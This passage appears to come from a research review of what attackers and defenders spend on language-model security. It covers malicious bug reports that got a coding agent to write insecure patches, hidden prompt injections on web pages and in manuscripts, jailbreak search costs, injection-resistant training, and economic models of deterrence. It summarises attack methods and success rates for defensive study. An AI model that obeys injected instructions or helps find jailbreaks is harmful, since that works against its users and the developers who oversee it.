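In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) measured what both sides spend when an attacker targets an automated repair agent. They had Devstral, an open-weight model that runs on consumer hardware, write 51 malicious bug reports for copies of five Python projects. Some reports asked the agent to undo a security fix, some to add insecure code, and others only to do pointless work.

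SWE-agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

| Step | Who pays | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---:|
| Writing the report | Attacker | $0.0003 |
| Checking it with the best filter | Defender | $0.0027 |
| Running the repair agent | Defender | $0.87 |

The best filter, OpenAI's o4-mini with a short instruction, caught 24 of the 51 reports (47%). At least 22 successful attacks would have got past it, so the attacker's writing cost per success would have risen from about 0.03 cents to at most 0.07 cents.

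For an attacker who only wants to waste the defender's money, one dollar pays for about 3,400 reports. Running the agent on all of them would cost the defender almost $3,000. Przymus and colleagues conclude that this imbalance favours attackers.

The filter can still be worth its cost even though checking a report costs nine times as much as writing one, because the defender has to compare the cost of checking with the loss it prevents. Every malicious report caught saves an 87-cent repair run, so on computing costs alone, the filter pays for itself if more than about one report in 150 is malicious. Preventing an insecure patch would be worth far more than the saved run.

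False alarms can cost more than the checks. The filter flagged three of 100 genuine reports from one of the projects. If a developer spent $5 worth of time on each false alarm, that would add an average of 15 cents per genuine report, more than 50 times the price of the check.

The 90% success rate counts patches the agent wrote, not patches a project accepted. GitHub's Copilot, used as an automatic reviewer, raised security concerns about 30 of the patches. Someone had to read its comments, though, and it marked many of them as low confidence. Together, the best filter and Copilot's review caught 35 of the 51 attacks. Two experts who read the bug reports judged that a careful person could stop most of the attacks.

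The attacker's figure covers only the tokens used to write each report. The skilled work of designing the attacks and building the software that produces them belongs in *F*. Length was not a factor, because the reports averaged only about 700 tokens. But an agent that handles more reports per session, or opens more files for each one, gives this kind of attacker more opportunities.

### Injections found outside the laboratory

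As Liu and colleagues note, news reports in 2025 revealed that some academics had hidden instructions in their manuscripts, in white or tiny text, to get better reviews from AI models. Hiding an instruction takes an author almost no effort, and the instruction reaches every AI reviewer that receives the full manuscript.

Google found that malicious injections in archived web pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues. The security company Palo Alto Networks also found disguised injections in its internet monitoring data. Neither company estimated how common injections are across the web.

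Many of the 15,387 injections in Khodayari and colleagues' full collection were not attempts to harm users. Some had more than one purpose. About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors. Nearly 8,900 tried to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense. About 1,500 promoted a product, person or source, and only 13 tried to extract secrets.

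In the web archive, site operators had placed 81% of the injections themselves. Their cost per page is close to zero because a single server setting can add the same text to thousands of pages. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, so an attacker can spend once on *F* and keep gaining readers for months.

In tests of whether models obeyed these injections, small context windows sometimes prevented an attack by accident. When the researchers supplied the full server response instead of plain text, models obeyed only 0.2% of the time, but 26% of runs ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. A longer window would let the model finish reading such pages, but how often it would then obey is unknown.

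Page counts measure how many injections people have published, but not how many agents read them, how many obeyed or what the attackers spent. Incident reports such as the GitHub case show that an attack worked, but not how many attempts failed. Neither kind of record is enough to calculate a cost per success.

Testing published injections as fixed texts can also make agents look safer than they are. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked on 0.5–4% of tasks, but an attacker who could adapt the text over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five. Attacks that had to change something in an application, and not just the agent's answer, succeeded less often, 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

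## Measurements of what it costs to break a defended model

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a success rate means little without knowing how many tries were made and what resources each one took. Several studies from 2026 measure how much money, how much computing power or how many conversation turns attackers need to succeed. Some defences increase these amounts many times over, but random search could still find a broadly effective attack on Grok 4.5 for about $58. None of these studies measures how the amounts change with prompt length.

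### What a fixed number of tries hides

An attack success rate measured over ten tries doesn't show how many tries it took to break a model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first try and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth, but both get an attack success rate of 100%.

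A test that allows only one try per request can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, first sent two small models one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. They then let an attacking model write and revise its own prompts, with up to ten tries per request.

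Each model was tested without a defence and with each of three defences. The self-reminder adds a safety note after the user's message. Spotlighting marks the message as data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. The layered defence combines the two and also has the model check its own answer before releasing it.

| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, one try | Qwen2.5 7B, ten tries | Llama 3.1 8B, one try | Llama 3.1 8B, ten tries |
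|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Attack success rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. For Llama, the single-try results alone gave no reason to prefer the self-reminder to spotlighting, but after ten tries spotlighting had failed almost twice as often as the self-reminder.

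Most of the attacker's gain came from repeated tries. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, an attacker who knew only that each try had failed broke the undefended model on 70, compared with 72 for an attacker who could read the answers. With the layered defence, the numbers were 41 and 48. Less informative refusals would therefore not have helped the defender much.

The ten-try tests took about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card, with the answers judged on a laptop. They produced 1,030 successful attacks, or about one every ten minutes. The layered defence also raised wrongful refusals on a deliberately difficult set of harmless requests, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

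### The price of a universal jailbreak

The FAR.AI leaderboard also gives the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a field. For the July 2026 edition, Timm and colleagues made 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known techniques. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, then put together another 500 by hand.

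| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Lower bound only | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Lower bound only | 0 |

The average is the total cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search therefore cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the formula for cost per success, this spending is part of *F*, the fixed cost of finding an attack. If an attacker reuses a $58 jailbreak 1,000 times, finding it adds about 6 cents to the cost of each use.

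Expertise greatly reduces the number of attacks to test. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random attacks was universal, compared with three in four of the expert's. But if the expert earned $100 an hour, 35 minutes of their work would cost as much as finding a jailbreak by testing random attacks.

Developers can protect a model in one field and leave it vulnerable in others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

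The counts of successful answers are probably too low, and the prices therefore too high. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human reviewers, the judges missed 24% of successful answers and wrongly counted 2% of unsuccessful ones as successful.

### How the leaderboard estimates a search

The $58 average spreads the cost of the whole search over 63 jailbreaks, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find the first. Their hypothetical attacker tries candidates in random order, testing each on eight requests. If a candidate works on at least four, the attacker expands the test to 103 requests, enough to be statistically confident that the jailbreak reaches the 75% threshold. The search stops at the first candidate that passes.

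With simpler symbols than the original, the estimate is

cost = *a* × [8 + *q*(103 − 8)] × (*N*/*W*) × *D*

Here *a* is the average price of one attempt and *q* is the share of candidates that pass the first test, so the expression in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. *N* is the number of candidates and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so *N*/*W* is the number of candidates the attacker has to go through. *D* corrects for similarity among the working jailbreaks. It equals 1 if they share no techniques beyond those common to every candidate, and it rises as they become variations on one idea.

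The similarity correction is debatable. An attacker who draws candidates at random will find one of ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as one of ten different ones. The correction makes more sense as a way to account for the developer's response, since a single fix may block all ten similar ones.

By this method, a jailbreak costs between $102 (chemistry) and $206 (hacking) for Grok 4.5, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges leave out biology, where the random search found no jailbreaks on any of the four models. Without the eight-request test, the same searches would cost about 5 to 11 times as much, up to $6,200 for hacking on Gemini. The dollar figures depend heavily on how efficiently the attacker searches, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

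All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Building them would add to *F*.

### What the lower bound covers

If no candidate works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead use the statistical rule of thumb that when 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 would work. Putting *W* = 3 into the formula gives a lower bound of about $14,200.

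This number is the same for the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, so it can't show which is hardest to break. It also applies to the average cost of a search, and a lucky attacker could find a jailbreak on the first try.

The bound covers only attacks that combine the leaderboard's 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly query the target and adapt to its responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them for every request and model would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The bound is therefore least informative for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models for which the leaderboard gives no other price. An adaptive attack on either might cost much less or much more than $14,200.

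The prices also go out of date quickly. Timm and colleagues plan to update the leaderboard with each major model release, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

### Training that makes injections harder to find

Most of the cost of a buried injection is the search for text that works. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues measured the cost of this search for SecPO, their method of training models to ignore injections, and compared it with the cost for MetaSecAlign, an older method.

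MetaSecAlign trains a model to prefer answering the user's request over answering the injection. To preserve the model's abilities, the training also penalizes it for moving too far from how the original model would respond to the same poisoned text. But the original model often follows the injection, so the penalty discourages the model from learning to ignore it. SecPO instead compares the model with how the original would respond without the injection.

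Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, another model tried 240 versions of an injection against the model being trained, and the training used the most effective one. This took 18 hours on 16 data-centre processors for Llama 3.1 8B. They then reused the resulting 19,157 examples to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight processors.

The test of this result used 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. An automated attacker could make up to 800 queries per pair. In each query, the agent attempted the whole task with a new version of the injection in its data.

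| Target | Cases broken, out of 80 | Mean queries per successful search | Mean cost of a successful search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 | 26 | $0.88 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with MetaSecAlign | 63 | 109 | $5.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 7 | 227 | $34.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 164 | $8.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 70 | $2.68 |

Compared with MetaSecAlign, SecPO cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo about ninefold. On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, the average success rate of three kinds of adaptive attack fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. The model remained about as useful, completing 91% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 90% before any defensive training.

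The attacks that still worked often presented the unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. On another benchmark, the agent also finished the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

### Why an average over successes is too low

The mean costs in the table exclude failed searches. If a defence made nine of ten targets unbreakable and left the tenth as easy to break as before, the average cost of a successful search on that tenth target would stay the same, even though the attacker would fail on the other nine.

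The cost of a successful search can be a misleading measure of how hard a model is to break. A successful search cost $8.64 on GPT-5.5, not much more than the $5.92 on Qwen with MetaSecAlign, but the attacker broke only nine cases on GPT-5.5, compared with 63 on Qwen.

The next table adds the failed searches, assuming that each used all 800 queries.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Queries in successful searches | Queries in failed searches | All queries per success |
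|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 1,690 | 12,000 | 211 |
| MetaSecAlign | 6,867 | 13,600 | 325 |
| SecPO | 1,589 | 58,400 | 8,570 |

By this count, an attacker needs about 26 times as many queries per success against SecPO as against MetaSecAlign, rather than twice as many. Each query also cost more against SecPO. If the failed searches cost as much per query as the successful ones, the cost per success rises from about $18 to $1,300.

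An attacker who can choose among many targets would give up on hopeless ones before reaching 800 queries. Half of the successful searches took no more than 53 queries against MetaSecAlign and 96 against SecPO. An attacker who gave up at those points would need at most about 130 queries per success against MetaSecAlign and 1,900 against SecPO, or about 14 times as many. The increase depends on when the attacker gives up, but at either stopping point it is much larger than the increase in the average over successful searches alone.

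These estimates rest on only seven successes against SecPO. With so few, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%.

The cost also depends on which models the attacker uses. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the injections, but they also released a version of the attack that uses cheaper models and can run all 80 searches to the 800-query limit for less than $200. If that version also broke seven cases, each success would cost less than $29, even though the target would be just as robust as before.

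### Counting computing power

Because token prices change, Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computing an attack uses in arithmetic operations. They estimate that a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens. For each attack, they calculate how much computing it takes on average to reach a 50% success rate.

The study covers ten open-weight models and three attacks. The template attack puts the request inside a prewritten prompt that disguises it. The rewriting attack has another model revise the prompt after each failure. The gradient attack uses the target model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes it less likely to refuse. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested.

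| Attack | Operations to reach 50% on the 0.5B model, in trillions | Operations to reach 50% on the 7B model, in trillions | Success on the 7B model within ten tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Template | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |
| Rewriting | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| Gradient | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |

The gradient attack cost 20 times as much on the larger model as on the smaller one, while the template attack cost less than three times as much. An attacker would use the template attack, so a defence adds little protection unless it raises the cost of the cheapest attack that works.

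A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took about 40% more computing to break with the rewriting attack than the original model. But the gradient attack, which had never reached 50% on the original, reached it on the version with extra training.

The reported totals call for some caution. They are supposed to include the operations of a judge model that reads about 2,000 tokens after every try, but by the 2*NL* rule, one such reading takes about 32 trillion operations, more than several of the totals.

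The method would also need changes before it could measure long-context attacks. For the template attack, *L* includes the target's answer but not the prompt. This omission hardly matters when the prompt is short, but reading a 500,000-token prompt would take up almost all of the computation. The 2*NL* rule also omits the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which makes up a growing share of the total as prompts get longer.

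### Cost relative to an undefended model

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) counts an attacker's effort in turns of conversation, separate attempts or rounds of revision, depending on the attack. It divides the average effort per harmful request by the attack success rate, then compares the result with the same figure for the undefended model as a ratio, which avoids the need for a common unit. The average includes requests on which the attacker failed, so it avoids the main problem with the SecPO figures.

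TRACE trains a model to assess the whole conversation before each reply, checking for signs of manipulation and comparing a harmless explanation of the user's aims with a harmful one. On Llama 3.1 8B, this training cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. The cost per success rose by a factor of 3.1 to 122, depending on the attack.

The factor of 122 comes from an attack called ICON, which succeeded on only two of 120 requests. One more success would have reduced the factor to about 80. For the other six attacks, the factor was between 3 and 12.

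The extra reasoning averaged 251 tokens per turn in harmless conversations, which would cost honest users about a cent at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. The trained model fully answered 93% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, the same share as the undefended model.

The number of turns is a poor measure of an attack's cost in dollars because the model rereads the earlier conversation at each turn. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over a ten-turn conversation, but 10,000 over ten separate one-turn attempts. A defence that prolongs the conversation can therefore raise the attacker's bill by a larger factor than it raises the number of turns, although caching reduces the difference.

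### Measuring cost at different lengths

None of the five studies measured the cost of an attack as a function of context length, and most used short texts.

| Study | Measure of cost | Length of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Dollars | One user message, sometimes with a follow-up |
| Chen and colleagues | Dollars and queries | Training inputs of up to 4,608 tokens |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Arithmetic operations | About 80 to 120 tokens for the gradient attack |
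| Miah and colleagues | Turns, attempts or rounds | Mostly conversations of ten turns or fewer |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | Success within ten tries | Attack prompts of up to 256 tokens |

This gap matters most for SecPO because MetaSecAlign was also trained on short texts, and its protection weakened sharply in long documents. SecPO may hold up better, but its AgentDojo results can't show what an attack would cost when the agent has 200,000 tokens of documents in its context window.

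A suitable experiment would give an adaptive attacker the same harmful requests at several context lengths, such as 2,000, 20,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens. It would test the same model with and without a defence, and record the model's refusals separately from those of any filter. The attacker would have a fixed dollar budget for fresh input, cached reads and output, and could spend it on a few long prompts or many short ones. The researchers would include spending on failed searches and report how the result changes if the attacker gives up sooner.

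Buried injections need a different version of this measurement, in which the surrounding documents grow while the attacker's goal stays the same. Researchers would measure the resources needed to find a working injection separately from how often it works once it is in place, because the attacker spends resources only on the search.

Long prompts make such experiments expensive. At Fable 5.2's prices, input for the 64,000 queries in 80 searches of 800 tries would cost about $1,000 with 2,000-token prompts and $256,000 with 500,000-token prompts. A smaller test, with 80 requests and 50 tries at each of the four lengths, would cost about $33,000 per model. If the long text came first and stayed the same across the tries for each request, caching could cut this to about $1,600, plus the cost of the answers.

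## Economic models of attack and defence

Whether anyone tries to break a language model depends on the price of doing so, what the attacker stands to gain, and how much the defender has spent to prevent it. Economic models of computer security combine these amounts. The best-known one implies that a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on security. If the attacker can react, the best amount may be much higher, or zero. Nobody appears to have estimated how this amount changes with context length.

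### Spending against a fixed threat

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. If the firm spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability *s*(0). Spending *z* dollars lowers that probability to *s*(*z*). Let *H* be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The firm's net benefit is then

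[*s*(0) − *s*(*z*)] × *H* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single threat in a single period. Each additional dollar spent on security reduces the breach probability by less than the one before. Enough spending can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero. The model also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, which Gordon and Loeb consider unrealistic for catastrophic losses.

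They worked out the best spending for two families of breach functions:

*s*(*z*) = *s*(0) / (*αz* + 1)<sup>*β*</sup>

*s*(*z*) = *s*(0)<sup>*αz* + 1</sup>

Here *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *s*(0)*H*, and is often much less. For example, in the first family with *H* = $400,000, *α* = 0.00001 and *β* = 1, the firm should spend $100,000, or 25% of its expected loss, if an attack is certain to succeed without extra spending. If the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding without extra spending, the best amount is about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss.

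In the second family, with the same *H* and *α*, the firm should spend nothing if the initial breach probability is below about 10% or above about 70%. Information below the lower threshold is already fairly safe, and above the upper one, spending reduces the breach probability too little to justify the expense.

### Why 37%, and when the limit fails

Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge showed in 2012 that the limit holds for any log-convex breach function, meaning one where each additional dollar cuts the breach probability by the same percentage as the previous dollar or less.

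The proof is short. Let *z*\* be the best spending and *x* the share of the original breach probability that remains, *s*(*z*\*)/*s*(0). The last dollar reduces the expected loss, *s*(*z*\*)*H*, by one dollar, which is a proportion of 1/[*s*(*z*\*)*H*]. Every earlier dollar reduced it by at least that proportion. Adding up the reductions over all *z*\* dollars gives ln(1/*x*) ≥ *z*\*/[*s*(*z*\*)*H*], and therefore

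*z*\* ≤ *s*(0)*H* × *x* ln(1/*x*)

The largest possible value of *x* ln(1/*x*) is 1/*e*, so *z*\* cannot exceed 37% of the expected loss.

The limit can fail if the last part of the protection costs no more than the first. Suppose a firm expects to lose $100,000, and each dollar spent on security reduces that loss by the same amount until $90,000 has eliminated it. Spending the full $90,000 leaves the firm $10,000 better off, while spending half leaves it $5,000 better off. The best amount is therefore 90% of the expected loss.

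A straight line like this breaks the rule that each dollar achieves less than the one before, but Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) presents curves that obey it. Some satisfy all the original assumptions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous brings the figure close to 100%. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples, though with functions further from the original assumptions. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 article on the model, acknowledges that the 37% rule does not always hold.

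The rule also assumes that new security spending has no fixed cost. That assumption poorly fits training a language model to resist attacks, because the developer has to pay for a whole training run to get the protection. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the optimal total spending as a share of the expected loss. If the fixed cost is large enough, the firm should not invest at all.

### When the attacker reacts

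A more basic limitation is that the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the firm spends. Real attackers may try harder against a better defence, or give up. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022; journal version 2024) adds an attacker who chooses how many times to try, an idea adapted from a Cold War model of weapons deployment.

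The defender moves first and the attacker responds, an arrangement that economists call a Stackelberg game. Each try costs the attacker *c* and works with probability *s*. The attacker gains *G* if at least one try works, so the expected profit from *y* tries is

*G*[1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*y*</sup>] − *cy*

Attacking stops being profitable once the success rate, *s*, falls to 1 − *e*<sup>−*c*/*G*</sup>. When the cost of a try, *c*, is small compared with the gain, *G*, this threshold is close to *c*/*G*, so the attacker gives up when the cost per success, *c*/*s*, reaches about *G*. In this state, called deterrence, the attacker's best choice is not to attack. Ebel and Mitra call the amount the defender must spend to reach it the price of deterrence.

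In one of their examples, the attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both 10. Each try and each unit of defence costs 1. A try works 75% of the time if the defender does nothing. The table shows the results of their formulas at four levels of spending. The number of tries can be a fraction because effort is continuous in the model.

| Defender's spending | Chance that a try works | Attacker's tries | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
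|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.7 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 2.2 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.5 |
| 6.9 | 10% | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

Spending 1.7 on defence would be best if the attacker made only one attempt regardless of the defence. In this model, the attacker responds to that spending by trying almost twice as often, so it achieves little. The attacker's effort peaks when the defender spends 2.2 and falls as spending rises further. Full deterrence requires four times the older model's optimum spending, but it is the cheapest of the four options overall.

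Deterrence is not always the best choice. In another example, each side has $100,000 at stake and each attempt costs $10,000. As the initial chance of success rises towards 80%, the defender's best spending climbs above $90,000. Beyond 80%, the defender should spend nothing, because deterrence would cost more than the loss it prevents and a partial defence would mostly provoke more attempts.

By the same rule, whether a defence deters attackers depends partly on token prices. The 500,000-token prompt costs $4 per try on Claude Fable 5.2, or about 15 cents with caching. If one success is worth $50 to the attacker, the attack is profitable only above a success rate of about 8% without caching, or 0.3% with it. A defence that deters attackers at full price may therefore fail to deter them when caching is available. Once a buried injection is in place, the victim pays for the tokens, so the attack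 is profitable at almost any success rate.

The model makes two simplifications that matter for attacks on language models. It treats tries as independent, although some requests are much harder to break than others. It also leaves out the fixed cost of finding an attack, though Ebel and Mitra acknowledge that large fixed costs would be realistic.

### A race to find the weakness

A developer can also look for weaknesses before attackers find them, and repair those that attackers have already used. Majumdar and Chavan (October 2026) treat these as separate investments in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*.

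The defender commits to two rates, and the attacker observes them before deciding how hard to search. The discovery rate *m* is how quickly the defender finds and fixes a weakness that nobody has exploited. At a rate of 2, this takes half a unit of time on average. If the attacker finds the weakness first, the defender fixes it at the repair rate *u*, so the attacker can use it for an average time of 1/*u*.

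The attacker gains *v* per unit of time while the weakness remains usable. Search effort *a* costs *c* per unit, paid in advance. Each unit raises the rate at which the attacker finds the weakness by *r*, the search productivity.

The attacker wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), so the expected profit is

(*v*/*u*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

Differentiating with respect to *a* gives the profit from a little more effort:

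*vrm* / [*u*(*ra* + *m*)<sup>2</sup>] − *c*

This is highest when *a* is zero, where it equals *vr*/(*mu*) − *c*. If the first bit of effort doesn't pay, no larger effort will. Attack therefore stops paying when

*mu* ≥ *vr*/*c*

The rule multiplies the two rates, so doubling either one brings the defender equally close to deterring attackers. Faster repair deters them by making a successful attack less valuable.

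Below the threshold, the attacker chooses the effort at which a little more would add nothing to the profit. Setting the derivative to zero and substituting the result into the odds of the race gives the probability of a compromise:

1 − √[*mu* / (*vr*/*c*)]

If the defender has reached a quarter of the threshold, for example, the attacker wins half the time.

### What deterrence costs in an example

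Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the game in abstract units. The attacker's gain *v* is 4, the search productivity *r* is 1, and the defender loses 8 per unit of time while a weakness is in use. Both *m* and *u* start at 1. Raising *m* by one costs 0.6, and raising *u* by one costs 1.2.

If the search cost *c* is 1, the threshold is 4, so the defender needs the cheapest combination of rates *m* and *u* whose product is 4. The total cost, 0.6*m* + 1.2*u*, is lowest when its two parts are equal, at *m* = 2.83 and *u* = 1.41. The total is then 3.39, of which the starting rates already account for 1.8. Deterrence therefore costs another 1.59, compared with an expected loss of 4 without it.

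If *c* falls to 0.5, the threshold doubles to 8 and deterrence costs 3.00. The table compares the defender's options, using the paper's formulas.

| Search cost *c* | Defender's choice | *m* | *u* | Extra spending | Probability of compromise | Spending plus expected loss |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Spend nothing extra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 4.00 |
| 1 | Deter the attacker | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 0% | 1.59 |
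| 0.5 | Spend nothing extra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 65% | 5.17 |
| 0.5 | Deter the attacker | 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 0% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | Tolerate some attack | 2.82 | 1.97 | 2.26 | 17% | 2.93 |

At the lower search cost, the defender does best to spend 2.26 and accept a compromise probability of about 17%. This saves only about 2% compared with deterrence, so a small change in any of the values could make deterrence the better choice.

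With these values, the switch to deterrence comes at *c* = 0.6. In general, deterrence is the best choice if the cost of raising *m* by one is no more than

*Hc* / (2*vr*)

where *H* is now the defender's loss per unit of time. This limit is 1 when *c* is 1 and 0.5 when *c* is 0.5, and the cost of discovery in the example, 0.6, lies between the two. Very cheap repair can also make deterrence worthwhile.

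When the defender tolerates attacks and invests in both rates, cheaper repair makes compromises shorter but not rarer. If the cost of repair in the last row of the table fell from 1.2 to 0.6, the defender would buy more repair and less discovery. The probability of compromise would stay at 17%, while the average length of a compromise would fall by about 29%.

If searching is very cheap for the attacker, prevention may not be worth any extra money. At *c* = 0.125, the best plan puts all the additional spending into repair. That plan costs the defender 4.10 in total, including expected losses, compared with 6.57 if repair stays at its starting rate and only discovery can improve. This result may apply to some buried injections, which cost very little to write.

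The game fits weaknesses that an attacker can use repeatedly, such as a universal jailbreak or an injection on a popular web page. It is less suitable when a single success does all the damage, as when a model explains how to make a weapon, because repairing the model afterwards does not undo the disclosure. The attacker must also know how good the defender is at finding and repairing weaknesses, which outsiders can usually only estimate.

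### Repairing attacks as the window grows

The race concerns one weakness, but Majumdar and Chavan also prove that repeated testing can eventually protect a system against every attack if three assumptions hold. The defender must fix each reported weakness by the next round of testing, later updates must not undo the fix, and testers must have at least some fixed chance, *ε*, of finding each remaining attack in every round.

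If there are *N* possible attacks, the chance that any is still open after *t* rounds is at most

*N*(1 − *ε*)<sup>*t*</sup>

The expected number of unrepaired attacks approaches zero as testing continues, but this can take a long time. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and each round tests one at random, including those already repaired. If each repair stops only the attack that testers found, repairing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and one repair stops a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

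A longer context window allows attacks that did not fit before, such as many-shot prompting with hundreds of examples. Majumdar and Chavan therefore let the window grow without limit. Under the same assumptions, the defender still eventually blocks each attack, and eventually blocks all the attacks that fit within any given length. However, there may never be a time when every attack is blocked.

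If a growing context window makes two new attacks possible each month and the defender repairs one a month, oldest first, every attack is eventually repaired. The defender repairs the hundredth attack in month 100, for example. But the number of open attacks grows by one a month and reaches 100 by then, so an attacker who needs only one will always find one that works.

The result for a fixed window gives defenders little practical reassurance, even though the leading models' windows have stayed at around a million tokens since early 2024. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different million-token prompts is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Testers can't try these one at a time, so real protection depends on repairs that cover large families of attacks.

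The evidence casts doubt on all three assumptions. Grok 4.5 improved on its predecessor in biology but not in other fields. Persuasive messages succeeded more often against Claude Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, which suggests that protection can weaken between versions.

Of the assumptions in these models, long context windows most weaken the one that testers will eventually find each attack. Testers who use only short prompts cannot find an attack that needs 500,000 tokens, and those who sometimes use long prompts may do so too rarely to be sure of finding it. Suppose the chance of finding a particular attack is 1/*t*<sup>2</sup> in round *t*, starting with the second round. The testers then have a 50% chance of never finding it. If the chance is instead 1/*t*, they are certain to find it eventually.

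To check that repairs last, Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and testing each update against all of them. The collection should also include harmless prompts, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything. At Fable 5.2's input price, running 1,000 past attacks of 2,000 tokens each would cost $16 per update. If each attack were 500,000 tokens long, the cost would be $4,000, before any savings from caching.

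### No calibration to context length

Majumdar and Chavan describe their values as illustrative and did not fit them to data on real attacks. No study found so far has calibrated their model to context length, so it is unknown whether a longer window moves a real system towards or away from deterrence.

The formulas show that a calibration would have to measure both the search cost *c* and the search productivity *r*, because longer prompts raise *c* but may also raise *r*. Suppose a longer window lets the attacker use prompts that cost four times as much but find weaknesses eight times as fast. The threshold for deterrence then doubles, as it did in the example when *c* fell from 1 to 0.5. If productivity only doubled, the threshold would halve.

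The defender's testing costs also matter. If *c* is 1 and the cost of discovery doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, deterrence is no longer the best choice, and the probability of compromise is again about 17%. If the attacker's search cost also doubles, deterrence remains the best choice. A higher price for long prompts therefore helps the defender only if it affects attackers more than testers.

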